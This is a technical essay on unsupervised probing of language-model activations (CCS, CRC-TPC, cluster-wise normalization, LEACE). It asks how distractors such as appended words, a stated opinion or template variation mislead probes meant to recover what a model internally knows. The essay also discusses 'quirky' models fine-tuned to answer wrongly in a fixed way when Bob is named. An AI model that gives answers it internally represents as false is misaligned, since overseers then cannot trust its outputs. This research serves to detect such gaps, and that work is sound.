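*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) about their paper, reports similar failures in newer models. They added cues of sycophancy, punctuation or tense to GSM8K problems, uncorrelated with whether the solution was correct. They centered the "Yes" and "No" activations of Llama 3.1 8B separately, but performance still fell for the most salient of these features. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, most methods picked out toxicity even when the prompt was about something else. Both texts in a pair contain the same comment, so its toxicity should cancel, just as "Banana" should. These results are consistent with an interaction between the distractor and the answer, although the experiments didn't test for one directly.

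Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) also used a meaningless marker in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, with results that at first seem to show the opposite. They applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, trained a probe, and checked whether it classified the two opposed statements consistently. In a control dataset, they replaced "not" with the string "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles".

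Sadiekh and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. Polar Consistency compares the probability of "Yes" after a statement with the probability of "No" after its opposite, and the Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements. In the larger models, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the two measures by 0.274 and 0.322 on average, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. They conclude that the probes respond to the meaning of negation rather than to surface patterns.

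The control supports a narrower conclusion because the "Yes" and "No" texts share its marker, "ttt", which could act as a distractor in the same way as "Banana". In the negation dataset, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, and the control replaces it with "ttt". A probe that detected only "ttt" would therefore classify about 52.6% of the control statements correctly. Accuracy would drop to near chance whether the probe had lost the meaning of "not" or was detecting only "ttt". Scoring the control probes on whether the statement contains "ttt", as Farquhar and colleagues did for their random words, would distinguish these cases.

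According to an extended version of the paper (2025), replacing "not" with "ttt" made the separation between harmful and safe statements collapse in GPT-2 Large, but a fine-tuned DeBERTa Large still showed much the same geometric pattern. DeBERTa's pattern can't depend on understanding "not", so some surface feature may be responsible.

Neither version gives much detail about normalization. Sadiekh and colleagues state that they normalized and centered the hidden states before training, but not whether they used separate means for "Yes" and "No". They also don't compare results with and without centering. The study is therefore evidence about what CCS probes respond to, but not about which distractors centering removes.

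### Distractors that change with the answer

Some distractors survive without any interaction because they already differ between the two texts. The sentiment of the two options in COPA is one example, and the location of the two countries in the cities dataset may be another. Such a feature enters the difference vector directly. If it is stronger in x+ for some pairs and in x- for others, its average difference is close to zero, so centering removes almost none of it.

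The two kinds of distractor look alike in the centered difference vectors, but not in the pair averages. "Banana" and "Shed" add g or -g to both texts, so the average of the two activations still shows which word a pair contains. If the two options in a COPA pair have equal and opposite sentiments, their effects cancel in the average, as truth does in the additive model. Searching the pair averages for distractors could therefore find the appended word but miss the sentiment.

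## How does normalizing within clusters work, and what did the tests find?

The interaction between the answer and an appended word survives centering because a single average covers both the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs. If a researcher averaged the two groups separately, each average would include that group's interaction, and subtracting the average would remove it. This would be per-template mean subtraction with the appended word as the template. Outside a planted experiment, the researcher doesn't know which feature to group by, so Laurito and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to find the groups.

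### The algorithm

1. Run both texts of every pair through the model and record the last token's activation at one layer.
2. Average the two activations in each pair.
3. Cluster these pair averages with HDBSCAN, requiring at least five pairs in a cluster.
4. Within each cluster c, compute the mean μ_c+ and standard deviation σ_c+ of the x+ activations, and likewise μ_c- and σ_c- for the x- activations.
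5. Replace φ(x+) with (φ(x+) - μ_c+)/σ_c+, and φ(x-) with (φ(x-) - μ_c-)/σ_c-.
6. Pool the normalized pairs from all clusters. Then train one CCS probe on them, or take the top principal component of their difference vectors.

HDBSCAN builds on an older algorithm, DBSCAN, which groups points that have enough neighbors within a chosen distance and treats isolated points as outliers. HDBSCAN runs DBSCAN over many distances and keeps the most stable grouping, according to *sklearn.cluster.HDBSCAN*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, which Laurito and colleagues count as an advantage over k-means. Their minimum cluster size of five and Euclidean distance are both scikit-learn's defaults, so they probably didn't tune the clustering to raise accuracy.

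HDBSCAN's handling of outliers could affect the results. The algorithm labels outliers -1 instead of placing them in a cluster, and Laurito's paper doesn't specify whether those pairs are treated as their own group or dropped. By default, HDBSCAN never returns a single cluster containing everything, so if the pair averages have no clear groups, most or all of them may end up as outliers.

### Why cluster the averages?

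The four-part example from the random-word experiment shows what each choice would do. The coordinates below are the appended word, the answer word, the interaction between them, and truth, with sizes 5, 10, 2 and 1 as before.

| Pair | Activation on x+ | Activation on x- | Pair average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, x+ true | (5, 10, 2, 1) | (5, -10, -2, -1) | (5, 0, 0, 0) |
| Banana, x- true | (5, 10, 2, -1) | (5, -10, -2, 1) | (5, 0, 0, 0) |
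| Shed, x+ true | (-5, 10, -2, 1) | (-5, -10, 2, -1) | (-5, 0, 0, 0) |
| Shed, x- true | (-5, 10, -2, -1) | (-5, -10, 2, 1) | (-5, 0, 0, 0) |

The averages fall into two groups, one for each word, and each group contains both kinds of correct answer. The difference vectors take four distinct values, (0, 20, ±4, ±2), so if we clustered them instead, a good algorithm would put each kind of pair in its own cluster. Every difference vector would then equal its cluster's mean, and centering would erase all the information in the vectors, including truth. Clustering the x+ activations alone would cause the same problem.

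With clusters based on the averages, the "Banana" means are (5, 10, 2, 0) for x+ and (5, -10, -2, 0) for x-. They include the interaction but not truth, because truth averages to zero within the cluster. The difference vectors after each kind of centering are:

| Pair | Centered over the whole set | Centered within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Banana, x+ true | (0, 0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Banana, x- true | (0, 0, 4, -2) | (0, 0, 0, -2) |
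| Shed, x+ true | (0, 0, -4, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Shed, x- true | (0, 0, -4, -2) | (0, 0, 0, -2) |

After whole-set centering, the interaction has a variance of 16 and truth has a variance of 4, so the first component sorts the pairs by word. After cluster-wise centering, only truth varies, so the first component sorts them by truth. Scaling changes nothing here, because every centered activation has length 1 in both clusters. Real activations would also vary in other ways. If an unrelated direction added a variance of 1, cluster-wise centering would move truth from second place, with 19% of the variance, to first place, with 80%.

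The switch depends on fairly pure clusters, because any pairs with the other word leave part of the interaction in place. In this example, truth comes first only when a cluster is more than about 93% pure. If every cluster contained the two words in equal numbers, cluster-wise centering would remove none of the interaction.

### When can HDBSCAN find the groups?

A distractor can dominate the principal components of the pair averages and still be hard to detect from the distances between those averages. Suppose the averages have 4,096 coordinates, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the appended word adds 5 or -5 to one of them. That coordinate has a variance of 26, against 1 for each of the others, so PCA would pick it out as the first component.

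HDBSCAN uses the distance across all coordinates. Two averages with the same word are typically √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5 apart, and two with different words are typically √(8,192 + 100) ≈ 91.1 apart. These distances vary randomly by about 1, which is more than the 0.6 that a different word adds, so many pairs would have a nearest neighbor with the other word.

Real activations are less extreme because much of their variance lies in a few directions. The calculation still suggests that a distractor has to account for a good part of the total variance of the averages, and that having more variance than any other single feature isn't enough. Clustering only the first few principal components of the averages might help. No published study seems to have compared this, or k-means, with the original choice.

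Small clusters also make the scaling step less reliable. With five pairs instead of 600, the random error in each standard deviation rises from about 3% to about 35%, so more of the shared content remains in the difference vectors.

### The design of the experiments

Laurito and colleagues mainly used Mistral-7B, reading activations at layer 24, three quarters of the way through the model. They chose this region because probes were more accurate there in preliminary experiments, so labels partly influenced the setup. They repeated the random-word and stated-opinion tests on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, at four depths in each model.

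Each dataset had one prompt template. The researchers trained probes on 70% of the pairs and tested them on the other 30%. They fitted 50 probes in each experiment to see how much the results varied. Logistic regression trained with labels served as a ceiling for the probes' performance.

The researchers applied cluster-wise normalization only to the training data. For the test data, they subtracted means and divided by standard deviations computed over the whole set, regardless of which normalization method they had used to train the probe. They did this because a probe should work on new pairs, including pairs from a different dataset that fit none of the training clusters, and because they wanted results comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

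This choice gives both normalizations the same test activations, so any gain must come from a better probe rather than easier test data. It also makes the test harder, because the interaction is still present when the probe classifies a new pair. In the worked example, the interaction doesn't affect a probe along the truth direction because the two directions are at right angles. If the cosine between them were 0.6, truth would contribute ±2 to each projection and the interaction ±2.4. The appended word would then determine the answer, even though training had found exactly the right direction.

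### Random words

For the first test, Laurito and colleagues repeated the random-word experiment on IMDb film reviews. The next table shows Mistral-7B's results on this test and the stated-opinion test. The last column shows the gain divided by the gap between whole-set normalization and logistic regression.

| Test | Method | Whole-set normalization | Cluster-wise normalization | Logistic regression | Share of gap closed |
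|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% | 70% |
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% | 59% |
| Stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% | 6% |
| Stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% | 72% |

With whole-set normalization, CCS and CRC-TPC predicted the sentiment of the reviews barely better than chance. Laurito and colleagues show in the published conference version that the CCS probes instead predicted the appended word accurately. Normalizing within clusters raised accuracy by 30 points for CRC-TPC and 24 points for CCS. It also usually did better across the six models and four depths.

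Plots of the first three principal components are consistent with the explanation based on interactions. When the two words are "banana" and "shed", the first component separates the words after whole-set normalization, but separates positive from negative reviews after cluster-wise normalization. CRC-TPC's accuracy confirms the change, since a top component that still followed a random word would score about 50%.

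The plots don't give the variance along each component, so the experiment shows that truth's rank changed but not how much its share of the variance changed. After clustering, truth could account for most of the variance or only slightly more than the next component.

For Mistral, clustering recovered most of the accuracy that the probes had lost to the random words, but both methods remained well below the 94% that logistic regression reached. Asking Mistral directly for the sentiment of the original reviews, without random words, gave 86%, which is also higher than either probe. Laurito and colleagues point out that direct answers were less accurate than probes on average. Direct answers averaged 74% over the six models, but Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B lowered this average by scoring 51% each.

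### A stated opinion

The second test used prompts that state Alice's randomly chosen opinion of each review. Clustering raised the average accuracy of CCS from 56% to 77% but left that of CRC-TPC almost unchanged.

Laurito and colleagues attribute the 21-point CCS gain to the removal of Alice's opinion. But under whole-set normalization, most of Mistral's CCS probes were near chance on the actual sentiment, and only a few of them followed Alice. The others must have found a different feature or no useful direction, so removing Alice's opinion can't fully account for the gain. The clusters may have isolated another feature, or scaling within them may have made the CCS loss easier to minimize.

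Judging by the CRC-TPC figures, Alice's opinion also doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for PCA. A top component that tracked her random opinion would score about 50% on sentiment, but this one scored 68% before any clustering. Logistic regression reached 85%, so there was still room for improvement. Either something else was limiting the top component's accuracy or the clusters didn't separate the two opinions well.

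The second possibility is plausible because the random word is the token where researchers read the activation. In the opinion prompts, the last token is the answer, and Alice's view comes two short sentences earlier. The pair average may therefore contain a weaker trace of her view, which would make the groups harder to find.

Results for the other models were similar on the whole, with smaller gains than in the random-word test. The exception was Phi-2, whose probes at the layer three quarters of the way through the model did worse with cluster-wise normalization than without it.

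Phi-2's reversal remains unexplained, and it means that clustering isn't always a safe default. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be generally less capable than the other models, but their figures for direct answers don't clearly support this. On the opinion prompts, Phi-2 answered 68% of the questions correctly, while Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B scored 51% and 50%, and neither showed the reversal. Direct answers are an imperfect measure of capability, though, because a model may represent sentiment well and still respond poorly to a particular prompt.

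With whole-set normalization, Alice's opinion often distracted the probes on these smaller models, but less strongly than Farquhar and colleagues had found on Chinchilla-70B.

### Prompts without a planted distractor

Clustering should make little difference if no feature divides the pairs into groups. Laurito and colleagues tested such a case with CommonClaim, a dataset with many questions based on common misconceptions. They used three prompts. The default prompt just asked whether an answer was true. The professor prompt presented the answers as those of Professor Smith, who had been told to interpret claims literally, research them carefully and avoid common myths. The literal prompt kept these instructions but left out the professor.

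| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC, whole-set | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CRC-TPC, cluster-wise | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS, whole-set | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS, cluster-wise | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |

No figure changed by more than one point. This is expected from how the method works, because a separate probe was trained for each prompt. Every pair in a training set contained the same instructions, so HDBSCAN could not use them to group the pairs.

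The near-identical results may mean that clustering is harmless when there is no distractor, or that the procedure hardly did anything. If HDBSCAN found no clear groups and the code treated all outliers as one group, normalizing within clusters would be the same as normalizing the whole set. The plots of the principal components look the same under both methods, which fits this possibility. Laurito and colleagues don't report how many clusters they found, so either explanation could be right.

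They conclude that there were no distracting features to remove and that the prompt changed the quality of the truth feature itself. This may be right, but with the default prompt, the top component scored 15 points below logistic regression. Logistic regression did equally well with all three prompts, so the default activations apparently contained as much usable information about truth as the others. Some of that information lay outside the top component, and clustering didn't bring it into that component.

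A repeat of this experiment on TruthfulQA was inconclusive because the accuracy of individual probes varied too much. Laurito and colleagues had preferred CommonClaim because they found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous.

### The implied opinion that caused no failure

The fourth experiment reused the examples in which Alice avoids the answer "company". These examples had misled almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla.

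Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate even on company texts with Alice's misleading examples in the prompt. A few were near chance, but none came close to the 0% that a probe following Alice would score. CRC-TPC classified every company text correctly. Because neither method followed Alice's opinion, the experiment couldn't show whether clustering helps when an opinion is implied.

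CRC-TPC's success is consistent with the earlier finding that PCA stayed accurate on Chinchilla, so the results disagree only about CCS. Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the disagreement, because the correct choice was prominent in Mistral's activations while Alice's bias was not.

Mistral was large enough to pick up Alice's habit. When asked directly, it answered 96% of the company questions correctly after neutral examples but only 39% after Alice's. Llama-3-8B fell from 97% to 17%, and Phi-2 from 98% to 39%. Mistral may represent Alice's bias along a low-variance direction at layer 24, or use it mainly in later layers. The bias might have more variance in a larger model at the layer where researchers read the activations, but testing this would require repeating the experiment on models of several sizes.

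Whole-set normalization was enough to find truth on company texts with Alice's examples. The top component of Mistral's difference vectors was right every time, even though the model usually gave the wrong answer.

### A later test on mathematics problems

The only later test seems to be by Canavan and colleagues, who tried cluster-wise normalization on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026. They showed the model a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K mathematics problem and asked whether the first was better. The prompt also said that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This addition lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, so there was a clear problem for cluster-wise normalization to fix.

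Canavan and colleagues found that cluster-wise normalization didn't noticeably improve either CCS or PCA over whole-set normalization. This result, reported in an appendix, comes from a single comparison on one model, and they did not run the method on all their other datasets. However, the distractor in their test is more realistic than a random word at the end of a film review.

The difference in datasets is a more likely explanation than the difference in models, since Laurito and colleagues found gains on the closely related Llama-3-8B. A random word creates two obvious groups because the same word appears in half of the prompts. The professor's answer is a different number in almost every problem, so the pairs share a relation (whether that number matches the first solution or the second) rather than a word.

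Clustering would help only if this relation were visible in the pair averages despite the variation between mathematics problems. If HDBSCAN grouped the pairs by type of problem instead, the professor would favor the first solution in about half of each cluster's pairs and the second in the rest. Centering within the clusters would then leave the professor's influence in place, as in the worked example with evenly mixed words.

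Canavan and colleagues didn't publish the composition of the clusters, so this explanation is untested. They assigned the professor's preference themselves, so they could easily test it by grouping the pairs by that preference, normalizing within the two groups, and comparing the result with HDBSCAN's. If accuracy recovered, the clustering step would be the problem and a different algorithm might help; otherwise, even perfect groups would not be enough.

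Cluster-wise normalization has not become standard. In 2025, Schouten and Bloem still described CCS as a method that works on mean-centered activations, without clustering.

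## Does normalization suppress distractors or only move them?

In the random-word experiment, cluster-wise normalization moved truth to the top component, but the change in rank doesn't show whether the word's influence was suppressed or moved. Normalization suppresses a distractor if it lowers the distractor's variance in the difference vectors relative to truth's. It merely moves the distractor if the influence reappears in another component, in an interaction with truth, or in the test data the probe classifies.

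Accuracy is a weak test of whether normalization suppressed a distractor or only moved it. Suppose the correct sentiment and the appended word are balanced and independent. They then correspond to the same answer in half of the pairs, where a classifier can match both, and to opposite answers in the other half, where it always matches exactly one. The classifier's accuracy on sentiment and its agreement with the word can therefore total as much as 150%. Laurito and colleagues obtained 81% accuracy with cluster normalization, so the same classifier could still agree with the word in up to 69% of pairs.

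The word stayed in the test data, which Laurito and colleagues normalized as a whole. The probe presumably succeeded because its direction was nearly perpendicular to the interaction between word and answer.

### What group centering can't reach

Group centering removes only what is constant within a group. If the clusters are pure, it removes the answer-word interaction but not an interaction between truth and the appended word.

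Suppose the model has a direction k for this combination. It is positive when a text is true and ends in "Banana" or is false and ends in "Shed", and negative otherwise. With s_i = +1 when x+ is true and u_i = +1 for "Banana", as before, the difference vector after perfect clustering is

2s_i t + 2s_i u_i k

Within the "Banana" group, u_i is always +1 but s_i varies. If x+ is true in half of each group's pairs, the t and k terms both average zero within each group, so centering changes neither. If t and k are also at right angles and the words are evenly split, the two variances are 4|t|² and 4|k|², so the interaction ranks first whenever k is longer than t.

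The table extends the earlier example, in which truth has length 1 and the answer-word interaction has length 2. It shows variances for a weak and a strong truth-word interaction.

| Part | Weak case, whole-set | Weak case, clusters | Strong case, whole-set | Strong case, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-word interaction | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Truth-word interaction (length 0.5 or 1.5) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
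| Truth | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Truth's rank and share | 2nd, 19% | 1st, 80% | 3rd, 14% | 2nd, 31% |

In the strong case, clustering suppresses one interaction but exposes another. The new top component classifies every "Banana" pair correctly and every "Shed" pair incorrectly, or the reverse, so its accuracy is 50%. Laurito and colleagues keep this second interaction in their equations and describe the remaining features as related to knowledge. That description is accurate, but such a feature can make a probe as inaccurate as the word did.

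How likely is the strong case? The truth vector is t + k in "Banana" pairs and t - k in "Shed" pairs, and the cosine between these two vectors is

(|t|² - |k|²) / (|t|² + |k|²)

The interaction outranks truth only when the model's truth vectors for the two groups point more than 90 degrees apart. That seems unlikely for a meaningless word, but it happens with negation, where Vicidomini's cosine of -0.415 implies that |k|² is about 2.4 times |t|².

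One remedy is to search each cluster separately. Within the "Banana" group, the difference vectors are 2s_i(t + k), so truth and the interaction combine into a single direction instead of two candidates. The drawback is that each cluster's direction has an arbitrary sign, and determining it takes one bit of outside information per cluster.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) may provide a natural case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it names Bob. For example, when checking addition, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. A feature that tracks the answer the model is about to give would match the truth in Alice's prompts and often contradict it in Bob's, much like a mixture of t and k.

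Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and CRC-TPC either on Alice's easy questions or on all questions from both characters, then tested them on Bob's hard questions. Their published averages imply that the larger training set lowered AUC from about 0.71 to 0.65 for CRC-TPC and from 0.71 to 0.58 for CCS. A truth-name interaction would explain this, but the larger set also added harder questions, so the names may not have caused the drop.

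### When clustering erases truth

Whole-set centering multiplies truth's variance by 4p(1 - p). Cluster-wise centering does the same within each cluster, using that cluster's own balance p_c. If cluster c contains a fraction w_c of the pairs, the fraction of truth's balanced variance that remains is

Σ w_c · 4p_c(1 - p_c) = 1 - Σ w_c (2p_c - 1)²

For two equally large clusters, with other variation at half of truth's balanced variance, this gives:

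| Balance in the two clusters | Truth variance remaining | Truth's share | Truth's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 67% | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.64 | 56% | 1 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.19 | 28% | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0% | none |

The dataset as a whole is balanced in every row, so checking the overall balance would not reveal the problem.

Centering within small clusters removes some of the variance along the truth direction, even when the clusters are unrelated to truth. In a random cluster of n pairs, each pair contributes 1/n of the mean that is subtracted from it, so centering leaves an average of 1 - 1/n of the variance. This is 0.8 for five pairs, the smallest cluster that Laurito and colleagues allowed. The loss is mostly harmless because it applies equally to every direction and so doesn't change truth's expected share of the variance. That share is expected to fall only when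 the clusters correlate with the correct answer.

### Do pair averages contain the answer?

Laurito and colleagues cluster the averages of contrast pairs because truth should cancel when the two activations are averaged. Schouten and Bloem rely on the same cancellation when they use the sum of the two activations to represent what the texts have in common. Laurito and colleagues list the cancellation assumption among their limitations, saying that it seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. They report no measurement of it.

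The truth term s_i t cancels in the additive model, but the shared content c_i can still encode s_i. In the film-review task, both texts contain the review, which determines the right answer. If the model represents favorable reviews with a vector r and unfavorable ones with -r, then c_i contains s_i r, and the pair average encodes the answer. The same applies to any question about a property of the shared text, such as whether a comment is toxic or a plan is dangerous.

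Mallen and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the shared text contains information about the answer. Several of their probes read the last token of the prompt, before either answer is appended. In a model that reads from left to right, that activation is identical in both texts of a pair. A final-layer probe trained on correct labels from Alice's prompts reached an AUC of 0.99 on hard sentiment questions and averaged 0.87 across the datasets. These models had been fine-tuned on the tasks, which probably made the answer easier to read. The result also doesn't show how much of this information reaches the pair average one token later. In addition, a probe trained with labels can use a signal far too small to shape the clusters.

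CRC-TPC's rise from 51% to 81% on IMDb is evidence that the clusters did not split the reviews cleanly by sentiment, because centering would then have erased truth. But centering could still have weakened truth. In the earlier example, where truth has a variance of 4 and unrelated variation a variance of 1, truth remains the top principal component until about 93% of the reviews in each cluster share a sentiment.

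The unmodified IMDb prompts are a better test because they have no appended word to dominate the clusters, so sentiment is more likely to. Averaged over six models, cluster-wise normalization tended to do better than whole-set normalization on these prompts too, though by a smaller margin. Sentiment therefore doesn't seem to determine the clusters in these models, perhaps because reviews differ in so many other ways.

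For a new dataset, about a hundred labeled pairs from the larger clusters would be enough for a rough estimate of 4p_c(1 - p_c). Without labels, shuffling the answer options would balance clusters based on sentiment, but it would also introduce the misleading signal described earlier.

### Erasing a feature whose labels are known

If a researcher knows the groups and doesn't have to guess them by clustering, erasure methods offer a guarantee. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformation after which no linear classifier can detect a chosen feature in the data used to fit the transformation. In one test, erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies reduced gender classifiers to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

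The guarantee extends the earlier result about centered "Yes" and "No" texts to any set of groups. If all groups have the same mean activation, no linear predictor of the group does better than a constant. A linear predictor scores a text as w · x + b. For any convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. If every group has mean μ, they all have the same average score, w · μ + b, so always predicting that score does at least as well. The converse also holds, so if the means differ, a linear classifier can use the difference to help predict the group.

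Many transformations equalize the means. *LEACE* is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x - W⁺PW(x - μ)

The matrix W whitens the centered activations, P projects them onto the directions that correlate with the group label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from the original activations removes the linear information about the label.

LEACE's whitening matters when the distractor isn't at right angles to truth. In the additive model with a = (3, 2), t = (0, 1) and no other content, the "Yes" activations are (3, 3) and (3, 1), and the "No" activations are (-3, -3) and (-3, -1). An ordinary projection that deletes the direction (3, 2) also deletes the part of t along it and keeps only 69% of truth's variance. LEACE sends the four points to (0, 1), (0, -1), (0, -1) and (0, 1), which keeps all of that variance. In this example, centering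 "Yes" and "No" separately gives the same four points. Both methods are also vulnerable to label imbalance.

LEACE is more convenient than group centering for new texts because it applies one fixed formula to every activation, while group centering requires a group label for each text.

### Erasing the wrong label

Erasing "Banana" with LEACE would not have fixed the random-word experiment. Half of the texts that end in "Banana" have the answer "positive" and half have "negative", so the answer-word interaction e averages to zero over them. The "Banana" and "Shed" means therefore differ only by the word vector g, which already cancels in the difference vectors. LEACE would remove g and leave e. To remove e, the researcher has to give LEACE the four combinations of word and answer as labels, or apply it to the difference vectors, where e separates the two words.

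He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Their simplest example is a representation that contains only the XOR of two independent coin flips. The XOR alone gives no information about either flip, but together with one flip it determines the other. In tests on four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, the attribute LEACE erased was still detectable in every model among images with the same value of the pair's other attribute. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on contrast pairs, but the random-word results suggest the same pattern.

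Erasure causes a different problem when the distractor is correlated with truth. Suppose a prompt reports a professor's opinion, which is right for 90% of the questions. Then 90% of the texts that agree with the professor are true, compared with 10% of those that disagree. LEACE forces both groups to have the same average score in every direction, including the truth direction. Because one group contains far more true texts, agreeing with the professor must now lower a text's score. He et al. show that this shift equals the difference between the two proportions, here 0.8, times the distance between true and false texts.

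Their formula gives the loss of accuracy from erasure. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with true and false texts two standard deviations apart in each group. Before erasure, a true text outscores a false one 92% of the time if the professor's opinion has no effect on the score. After erasure, the true text wins only 61% of the time when the professor is right and 99% of the time when the professor is wrong, so the professor's influence has changed sign rather than disappeared. If the noise in the two texts is independent, overall accuracy falls from 92% to about 65%.

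He et al. avoid this by erasing the distractor separately within true texts and false texts. In chest X-rays, where a chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung, their variant recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. But it needs truth labels, which unsupervised methods are meant to work without.

### What removing a mean does and doesn't prove

Roger had studied a related operation in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, with truth itself as the feature to remove. Deleting the direction between the mean activations of true and false texts reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy. Deleting the direction that CCS had found barely changed accuracy. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all datasets, it fell from 92% to 91%. Twenty rounds of finding a probe and deleting its direction lowered average accuracy only slightly.

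This matters because the obvious way to remove a distractor is to train a probe for it and delete the probe's direction. Roger's results suggest that most of the information would remain in other directions. The difference between group means is a much better direction to delete.

Roger also concluded that truth isn't intrinsically redundant in the activations, since deleting one direction removes everything a linear probe can use. One commenter objected that this might be a fact about linear algebra, and reproduced the result with random points that had two informative coordinates. The theorem behind LEACE supports this objection for supervised probes, because deleting the direction between the two class means makes those means equal in any dataset.

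The other objection concerned the word "redundant". If a hundred coordinates each hold the same number plus a little noise, any one of them is enough to recover the number, so the storage is highly redundant. Yet subtracting the coordinates' average from each one removes the number from all of them. By this argument, only a nonlinear feature could survive the deletion of the right direction.

A reply in the same discussion pointed out that means are sensitive to outliers. Suppose nine texts in group A have the value 1 and one has -9, while nine texts in group B have the value -1 and one has 9. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a threshold at zero sorts 90% of the texts correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses and so doesn't apply to accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover PCA either, because PCA ranks directions by variance, and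 this coordinate still has a variance of 9. A distractor can therefore remain in the top component even when the group means are equal.

### VINC-S and the missing comparison

EleutherAI used LEACE to erase the answer side and the paraphrase in VINC-S, a successor to CCS. VINC-S scores directions by a weighted sum of variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision terms, which give the method its name. The invariance term rewards a direction for giving paraphrases of a statement similar scores.

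There was good reason to target paraphrases. Mallen and colleagues had used LEACE in their own CCS and CRC-TPC runs, but only to erase the answer word. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, with three kinds of template. Their published ratios imply these approximate AUCs for Mistral-7B:

| Method | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed, with a standard question at the end |
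|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| CCS | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

With mixed templates, erasing only the answer word was not enough for either unsupervised method to find the truth direction. Both fell to about the level of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, which scored 0.56. Logistic regression's score barely dropped, so the activations still contained information about the truth. Variation between templates had most likely pushed this information out of the top component, as the variance formula for pooled templates predicts.

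EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the same benchmark. Averaged over all layers, with the standard question at the end, VINC-S reached a transfer AUC of 0.648 with its best settings. The difference between the means of true and false examples, which requires labels, reached 0.630, and CRC-TPC reached 0.611. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

These figures don't show what erasure contributed. Both baselines are special cases of VINC-S with different weights on the four terms, so they presumably used the same erased activations, and EleutherAI reports no run without erasure. The gap between 0.611 and 0.648 comes from the choice of terms, since the best settings dropped the negative-covariance term that CRC-TPC includes. The evaluation also subtracted the scores within each pair and averaged them over paraphrases, which cancels some of what LEACE is meant to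 erase, even without LEACE. The standard ending had already solved most of the template problem for CRC-TPC on Mistral-7B.

The choice of labels may also matter. If LEACE receives the answer side and the paraphrase as two separate labels, it removes the average answer-word offset and the average content of each template. It doesn't remove differences in the answer-word offset between templates, because these are interactions between the two labels. A useful experiment would run CRC-TPC on mixed templates with no erasure, with separate labels and with joint labels, and compare the truth direction's rank in each case.

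The table below combines these results with the earlier ones. It assumes balanced answers. The scaling column describes centering each coordinate and then dividing it by its standard deviation. LEACE receives labels for the distractor in each text.

| Distractor | Per-template means | Scaling | Clusters | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word, same offset in every pair | Removed | Untouched | Removed | Removed |
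| Answer-word offset that differs between templates | Removed | Sometimes reduced | Removed if clusters match templates | Removed only with joint labels for answer and template |
| Appended word combined with the answer | Untouched if words are evenly split, otherwise reduced | Sometimes reduced | Removed if clusters match words | Removed only with joint labels for word and answer |
| Appended word combined with truth | Untouched | Sometimes reduced | Untouched | Untouched |
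| Contrast unrelated to truth, such as which option is more pleasant | Untouched | Sometimes reduced | Untouched unless clusters match it | Removed |
| Contrast correlated with truth, such as a usually correct opinion | Untouched | Sometimes reduced | Harmful to truth if clusters match it | Harmful to truth |
| Shared property that decides the answer, such as a review's sentiment | Untouched | Harmful to truth if it occupies the same coordinates | Harmful to truth if clusters match it | Harmful to truth with joint labels for property and answer |
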